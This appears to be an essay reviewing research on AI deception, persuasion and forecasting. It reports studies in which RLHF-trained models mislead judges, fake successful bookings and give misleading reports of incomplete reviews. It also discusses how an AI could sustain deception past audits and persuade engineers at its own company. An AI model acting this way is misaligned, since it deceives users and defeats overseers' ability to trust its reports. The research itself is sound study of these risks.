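The best-known experiments on this question date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each question, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. They paid both groups more for correct judgements.

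Training made people much more likely to approve wrong answers:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
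| Programming, two easy unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests people tried. In one case, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program was clearer and passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but it failed the judge's first test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

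Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code for the reading experiments and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never saw the stories, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer correctly. It ended up choosing the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

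Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and no longer fell as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so switching to a newer model may explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and tested only one of the three set-ups. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

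Real people did approve more of the wrong answers, so the human results still have some value, but they no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Together, the two experiments fit the theory fairly well. The model became more convincing when the judge could not check the story, and more accurate when the judge could. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how often it has much effect when the feedback comes from paid raters.

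### Users and audiences

Feedback from a product's users is easier to exploit, because the system talks to the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened.

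In another setting, people discussed personal problems with the model, and some of them gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected little or no change.

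The researchers designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, so the experiment does not measure how many real users are exploitable. But the 2 per cent result means that the problem can arise even if a developer has few such users. Milder versions have appeared in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to favour responses that agree with them, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become too flattering.

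Competition for customers or votes may have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated people, and trained each model on the versions the audience preferred. A third model checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. These problems became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

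The headline percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Misrepresentation in the same model's sales pitches rose by 57.1 per cent under one training method, but only from about 9 to about 15 pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. That model's share of sales hardly changed, so the false claims did not seem to be winning customers. The other model's social media posts became more popular and less misleading.

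El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). What a model learns from a simulated audience can therefore work on people. But participants may have preferred the trained model's descriptions because they were livelier, and the experiment did not test whether the false details helped.

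### What current models leave out of their reports

The strongest recent evidence concerns models' reports on their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review every file in a collection. Tasks included checking a set of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers compared each final report with the record of what the model had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the model had seen a single line that appeared only in that file.

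The models left some files unreviewed in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 attempts. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Reports were misleading for 40 of Claude Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews and 56 of GPT-5.6-sol's 59. Reviews falsely reported as complete missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as reviews that covered every file.

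Nobody had told the models to hide anything, and the prompts asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. Some of the false claims may be careless mistakes, since a model could lose track of what it has opened. Smyth and colleagues deliberately measured false reports without judging intent, and they tested finished products, so they could not trace the habit to any part of the training. Still, the habit is what we would expect if the argument about mistaken judges is right, because people like to hear that a job is complete and few check which files the agent read.

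Newer models have a related fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests the new models did about as well as their predecessor, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Models often recognise when they are being tested, so these results are an imperfect guide to how they behave elsewhere.

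### Learning to lie and learning to catch lies

People are bad at telling from a person's words and manner whether that person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged statements without any other evidence. They were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Professionals who deal with liars, such as police officers, did little better.

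Poor feedback probably explains part of this. A detective who believes a false alibi may never find out. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues, people described how they had discovered a recent lie. Most had learned of it from a third party, physical evidence or a confession, often days or weeks later. The study covered only lies that had been discovered. People who kept diaries of their own lies for DePaulo and her colleagues reported that others had discovered only a minority of them.

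Learning to lie is somewhat easier than learning to detect lies, because liars can see at once whether the listener hands over the money or drops the subject. That is enough for them to learn which stories work. An AI system in training can test far more stories than any human liar and gets a score for each one, while the people who rate it get no feedback on whether their ratings were right.

We can use the formula for wrongly recorded results to see how much people could teach a system about honesty if they judged it only by its words. The figures from Bond and DePaulo give J = 0.47 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.08. If people's mistakes were random, a developer would need about 1 ÷ 0.08², or 156, times as much feedback as from perfect judges. A large company could perhaps afford that. But the mistakes are not random, because people find some lies more believable than others, so the feedback is biased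 and more of it would not help. (These experiments also tested human liars, and people may be better or worse at judging a machine.)

Developers can give a lie detector accurate feedback by training a model to lie, because they then know which of its statements are false. But the detector may not work on lies that developers did not train a model to tell. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. In earlier research on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, the method could compare a flawed program with a sound one and give the flawed one the more suspicious score about 99 per cent of the time. On the models that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. There may have been nothing to detect, since a model can learn to write programs that pass easy tests without representing them internally as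 wrong.

Checking a claim against other evidence is a better way to detect deception than studying how the claim is made, whether it comes from a person or a machine. When a model claimed to have read a file, Smyth and colleagues could check the claim against a record of every file it had opened. Someone with such records, and time to look at them, can judge correctly much more often than 54 per cent of the time. A liar has the greatest advantage where there are no records, or where nobody can tell what the right answer would have been.

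### Keeping up a false front

All this evidence concerns deception in one answer, or at most a short conversation. A system that secretly pursued its own ends inside a company would have to mislead people for months. During that time, those people could compare what it said in March with what it said in June, question others and go through its records.

Even a very good liar would be unlikely to go undetected for 180 days by luck. If a system got away with 99 per cent of its lies and told one a day, its chance would be about 16 per cent (0.99¹⁸⁰). This assumes that the chance of detecting each lie doesn't depend on the others, but the lies also have to be consistent, and 180 statements make 16,110 pairs that might contradict each other. A careful deceiver would lie as seldom as possible, though, and with one lie a week its chance would be about 77 per cent.

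Current training gives models almost no practice at long-term deception. Raters score answers soon after they are given, and nobody rewards a model for a cover story that holds up for months. Games of negotiation and betrayal such as Diplomacy come closer, but they end within hours or days, and players cannot search each other's files. In the one small test available, Williams and colleagues trained their model on conversations of up to 10 steps instead of one or two. Training became unstable, and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

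A system might also sustain a long deception without having practised one. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times without any such rehearsal, and investigators reached their verdict on him more than five years after his last win. He was good at organisation and secrecy, had help, and could prepare for the tests he faced. An AI with strong general planning skills and a perfect record of its own statements would have some of the same advantages. The skill it needed would depend largely on how closely anyone checked. In an office where nobody checks its work, an agent could keep up a deception for months with no more skill than the models in Smyth and colleagues' tests already have.

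### Can developers train it out?

One objection to this argument is that these habits are shallow. A model that has learned to say "All files reviewed" may have picked up a phrase that people like rather than a general strategy of misleading them. OpenAI's latest results give this some support. Extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced how often it failed to mention obstacles, and a deep-seated aim would presumably be harder to change.

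Other results suggest that misbehaviour learned in one setting can spread to others. Williams and colleagues often saw this in their models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed this up and released their models for others to study, but low rates of misbehaviour and fairly wide error bars made part of their work hard to interpret. It is not yet clear how far learning to please raters leads to more general misbehaviour.

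A second objection is that training can punish deception as well as reward it. Karnofsky suggests random audits, in which people try especially hard to find the right answer and impose an extra penalty for wrong answers they would otherwise have believed. Suppose a convincing false answer scores 1 point, an honest "I don't know" scores 0.2, and a false answer that an auditor catches loses 9. If auditors catch a share c of false answers, deception scores (1 − c) − 9c on average, which is less than honesty scores once c is above 8 per cent. If auditors recognise only half of the false answers they examine, they would have to examine more than 16 per cent of answers to reach that rate.

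This argument is weak because auditors who catch half of all false answers may recognise some kinds every time and others never. Training would then discourage only the kinds they recognise. Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. Filtering stopped the false claims about completed bookings, but the trained model more often talked users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Adding standard safety examples improved the models' scores on safety tests but didn't make them much safer, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

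Better raters are the most promising remedy. In an additional test, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, and the resulting models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Chandna and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting the reward model read the story. For coding agents, a developer can give raters the record of what the agent did, or have another program compare that record with the agent's own report.

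These remedies depend on raters having something to check the model's output against. Raters can look up a passage in a story or a line in a log, but to score a ten-year business strategy, they have only the plan and the arguments for it. Until the plan's results are known, developers may not be able to tell whether training has made the model better at planning or just more convincing.

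## Persuasion: are skilled humans already near the limit?

Political canvassers rarely learn whether a doorstep conversation changed a vote. The ballot is secret, and voters' reactions can mislead, since a friendly voter may be unmoved and one who argues may change their mind a week later. Even a canvasser who could see every ballot would struggle to learn much. If a visit raises the chance that someone votes for a candidate from 50 to 51 per cent, the canvasser would need to visit about 39,000 voters, and leave as many alone, to have a good chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula used to compare two medical treatments.

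The true effect may be smaller still. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. They argue that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

People could therefore have practised political persuasion for centuries without getting very good at it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, but this depends on trained people already being close to the limit.

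### How well professionals judge a message

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 172 written messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as cannabis and border security. They showed some of the messages to randomly chosen people and compared these people's opinions with those of people who had seen none. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well each message had worked.

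Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public expected much larger effects than the professionals did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully more accurate. Of the professionals, 91 per cent had worked directly on messaging, but long experience and expertise on the issue did not help.

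The test may make the professionals look worse than they are. Campaigners had chosen all the messages and had probably already dropped the worst ideas, so the rest may have been hard to tell apart. In another study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven public health messages better than laypeople did, though all three groups overestimated the effects. Judging a written message is also a different skill from persuading someone in conversation, where the persuader can hear and answer objections.

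Some campaigns now test their advertisements instead of trusting their judgement. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns, mostly Democratic, ran through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement raised support for a candidate, measured straight after viewing, by 2.3 percentage points in the lower-level races of 2018, 1.2 points in those of 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half the average effect.

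Popular theories about what makes an advertisement work, such as attacking the opponent, stirring up anger or giving new facts, explained very little of this variation. Features that correlated with success in 2018 did not in 2020, so a campaigner who learned from one election could easily draw the wrong lesson for the next.

Testing can still find the better advertisements. If a campaign in 2018 had made five and known exactly which was best, that one would have gained about 4 points on average instead of 2.3. In the 2020 presidential race, it would have gained about 1.1 points instead of 0.8. Real tests are less exact, but in simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, campaigns often did best by spending more than a tenth of their media budget on testing. Since experiments could find the better advertisements, professionals' poor intuition seems to come at least partly from poor feedback.

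### AI against champion debaters

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but recent ones have overtaken even experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the statement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

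The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world champions. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

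| Human persuaders | Practice and feedback | Opinion shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 conversations; learned only whether they had advanced | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 5 conversations; no results | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 25 conversations in all; saw how far they had shifted people | 9.7 | 4.1 |
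| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each in their careers; no practice on the task | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The figures come from several statistical models, so they do not add up exactly.)

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. The best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI persuasion is now superhuman in text conversations with strangers.

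But the AI has not beaten a team of experts with their usual tools. The debaters worked alone, could not paste in prepared text, and could not start typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but acknowledge that the rules may have slowed the debaters down.

### What feedback did for the debaters

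In the first experiment, nobody told the human persuaders how far they had moved anyone's opinion, so they might have lost because they had no chance to learn. In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also read the AI's instructions, chat with it, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

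After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect or may have closed much of the gap.

This is weak evidence that people cannot learn persuasion from good feedback. The coaching tool provided results that had been missing, but each debater had them from only about 20 conversations, and a single result is very noisy because people change their answers for many reasons. If the shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a debater would need about 1,570 conversations with each of two tactics to detect a 2-point difference between them.

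Long experience did not help the professional canvassers much either. They moved opinions about as far as the amateurs who had won the tournament. But they worked for a fundraising firm, so many of them may not have been used to arguing about government policy.

### More facts in less time

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed some of the AI systems to human speed and had them write replies of about 55 words. These systems only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

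The limits also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants rated the slower AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it. The difference in whether they felt understood was much smaller.

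The experiment changed speed, length and the number of facts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. People may find a case with many facts more convincing, or they may be more likely to come across the one fact that matters to them. A long, instant reply may also give them less chance to think of objections.

The tie gives sceptics some support, because it suggests that AI was no better than a well-prepared champion at choosing what to say in 55 words. But the unrestricted AI was more persuasive than any human, so even the champions had not reached the limit of persuasion in a text conversation.

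AI also did this without the long practice on people that sceptics thought it would need. The researchers used ordinary commercial models and told them to argue with facts and evidence. Most of the skill probably transferred from knowledge and fluency that the models had gained for other purposes. Practice on people may still have helped, because developers train these models on human ratings, and the researchers had chosen their instruction based on earlier experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

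Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Training an AI on feedback from such an audience would do little to make it more honest, as with feedback from the raters whom models learned to mislead.

### Asking for money

Fundraisers get better feedback than political canvassers, since they soon find out whether someone gives. In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

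Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave donated more on average. Its instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well in an earlier experiment.

This makes it harder to attribute the humans' loss entirely to poor feedback in their careers. The setting may have mattered more, since people who raise money in person can't use their voice and manner when they type.

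### Training on measured changes of opinion

Developers could also train AI on how much it shifts people's opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues, and measured each person's opinion before and after. They used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

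Using a reward model to choose among possible replies added 2.32 points to the open models' persuasive effect. Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and matched a much larger commercial model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were so similar that choosing among them mattered little. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

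Telling a model to use facts and evidence achieved about as much as the reward model. It added 2.29 points compared with telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Information about the individual listener added less than half a point.

The reward model could only choose among replies that the persuading model had already written, whereas RL would change what the model writes. Training on real results could therefore add more than the reward model's modest gain. Other training can make a large difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation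 would add about 1.6 points.

They also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of model, instruction, personal information and training they had tested. It would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

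The false claims may be a side effect of trying to say more. Llama 3.1-405B made more false claims when told to make up information, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Still, the reward model made the open models slightly less accurate, and the newer version of GPT-4o was much less accurate than the older one.

Outsiders would need records of conversations and their measured effects to repeat this training. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations from the 2026 experiments, partly because the full set could help someone train a persuasive model.

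### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the persuader talked to people who had agreed to discuss politics, which is rare outside a laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third group did too, but afterwards had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

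Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

A chatbot that has to wait for its user to mention an economic policy may get few chances to argue. The small effect may therefore come from too little exposure rather than from weak arguments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models told to argue for one side changed people's views, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect.

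Karthik Tadepalli gives a broader reason for doubt in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Any campaign or intelligence agency can now use these models. Tadepalli argues that if they work as well in practice as in experiments, we should see signs of it, and that there are none. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

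Both are probably right that attention limits how much AI can change public opinion. But the lack of visible effects is not strong evidence, for the same reason that canvassers learn so slowly. If AI moved the vote in an election by one point, nobody could tell from the result.

Attention is also less of an obstacle when the target is someone who already talks to the AI every day, such as an engineer who works at the company that runs it and asks it for advice. The comparison with the 21-point conversation suggests that the AI would be more persuasive if it argued its case openly than if it dropped hints.

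### Acting against one's own interest

Most of this research does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People sacrifice nothing when they change their opinion on a government policy, and very little when they give part of an unexpected £1 to a good cause.

An AI that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes sizeable effects on political actions, including signing petitions. But the effects on opinions and on actions could be unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action. Packing a conversation with information, the method that beat the debaters, may therefore be the wrong way to get someone to take a risk.

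*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to the prediction, since it is usually bad for people to believe falsehoods. The researchers had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. But arguing for the theory had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, and a later correction undid the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy.

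*When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al.) tests the prediction more directly. Participants could earn money by answering quiz questions correctly, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, led participants to wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did, which reduced the participants' earnings. They acted against their own interest because the AI had misled them about the facts, much as victims of fraud do.

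That is evidence against the prediction, but only at low stakes. The human persuaders were not trained experts, and losing a small quiz bonus is different from handing over savings or a company's passwords. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention research in which AI persuaded people to buy things, but a purchase tests the prediction only if it was a bad deal for the buyer.

A better test would give participants a larger sum, perhaps £50, and have AI systems and experienced salespeople try to talk them into a poor investment. The researchers could refund any losses. They could not ethically go much further, so evidence about serious harm may have to come from real fraud cases, where investigators often cannot tell how much of the persuasion the AI did.

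### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the conversations. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

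The fading of persuasive effects matters a great deal for an attempt to change a country's politics, unless AI can keep repeating the conversation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Fading matters much less when one decision is enough, such as transferring money or granting access to a computer system, because changing one's mind later doesn't undo it.

### Speech and warnings

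AI's advantage might be smaller in speech. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say, and few listeners would sit through many of those. Speaking would help a human expert, because the debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute. People can also build trust face to face in ways they can't over chat.

On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. AI can also talk. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, but we can't infer from this how AI compares with a skilled human caller.

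Warning people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI always did the persuading, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might resist harder if they had more to lose.

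Teaching people about AI persuasion looks more promising than a label, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson helps. People may also refuse to engage with AI persuaders. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in Britain and the United States imagined being contacted by a campaign, and judged it more harshly if it used AI or set out to change their minds. But people who disapprove of an imagined chatbot may still find it hard to resist a real one that can answer all their objections.

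## Forecasting world events: does low predictability stop AI?

A government considering sanctions has to guess how the other side will respond, and most long-term plans depend on guesses like this. Forecasts are easier to score than plans, because forecasters can write down a probability and check it once the outcome is known. Narayanan and Kapoor used geopolitical forecasting as a test of their view that irreducible error keeps AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good at forecasting as the best people.

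### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

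We can't learn much from one score, because good forecasts can be unlucky. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, the ceasefire has a probability q. The expected score is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error and q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. If q is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 70 per cent averages 0.21, the best possible score. One who says 90 per cent averages 0.25, the same as one who says 50 per cent. But nobody can observe q, so an average score of 0.21 could come from a perfect forecaster answering hard questions or a mediocre one answering easier questions.

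### How people became better forecasters

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed even about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) says the specialists were barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance as forecasts reached about five years ahead.

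From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers as the Good Judgment Project, and won. They randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and some to an hour of training in habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent and that teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Each year the project also put the most accurate 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. About 70 per cent of them stayed in the top 2 per cent the following year, compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected if their success had been luck.

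The project was partly a search for talent, then, but it can't have been only that, because training and teamwork also helped people whom nobody had selected. The search itself depended on scoring, since reputation is a poor guide to who forecasts well. (The superforecasters' teams probably helped them stay on top, so the 70 per cent doesn't measure talent alone.)

Scoring also made the environment kinder. A pundit who says that war "might" break out never gets clear feedback, whereas a volunteer who gave it a 30 per cent chance by June got a score in June. But the organisers achieved this partly by asking about nearer events. Most of their questions closed within a year, while many of Tetlock's earlier ones had looked several years ahead. The project therefore showed that useful cues exist for events some months away, but not whether anyone can forecast politics five years ahead.

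### From 20 points behind to a tie

The forecasting site Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores per question, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Period | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
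|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, a forecast of 61 per cent scores 20 points more than a forecast of 50 per cent. A lead of 0.26 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals have also lost most of their advantage. In spring 2026, nine of the ten outscored every individual bot, but in summer only four did.

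In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). But luck plays a large part in such contests, so the team comparisons are better evidence. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and more than a thousand people entered.

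ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, supports the same conclusion. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The Institute had extrapolated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters in November.

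Harford gives the autumn scores on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the best AI, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

The human figure is out of date because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. They also answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. The company Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although much of their skill comes from teamwork and updating.

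Another worry is that forecasters may simply copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them on some questions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that superforecasters added far more information beyond the price than AI models did, though it had only one round of human forecasts.

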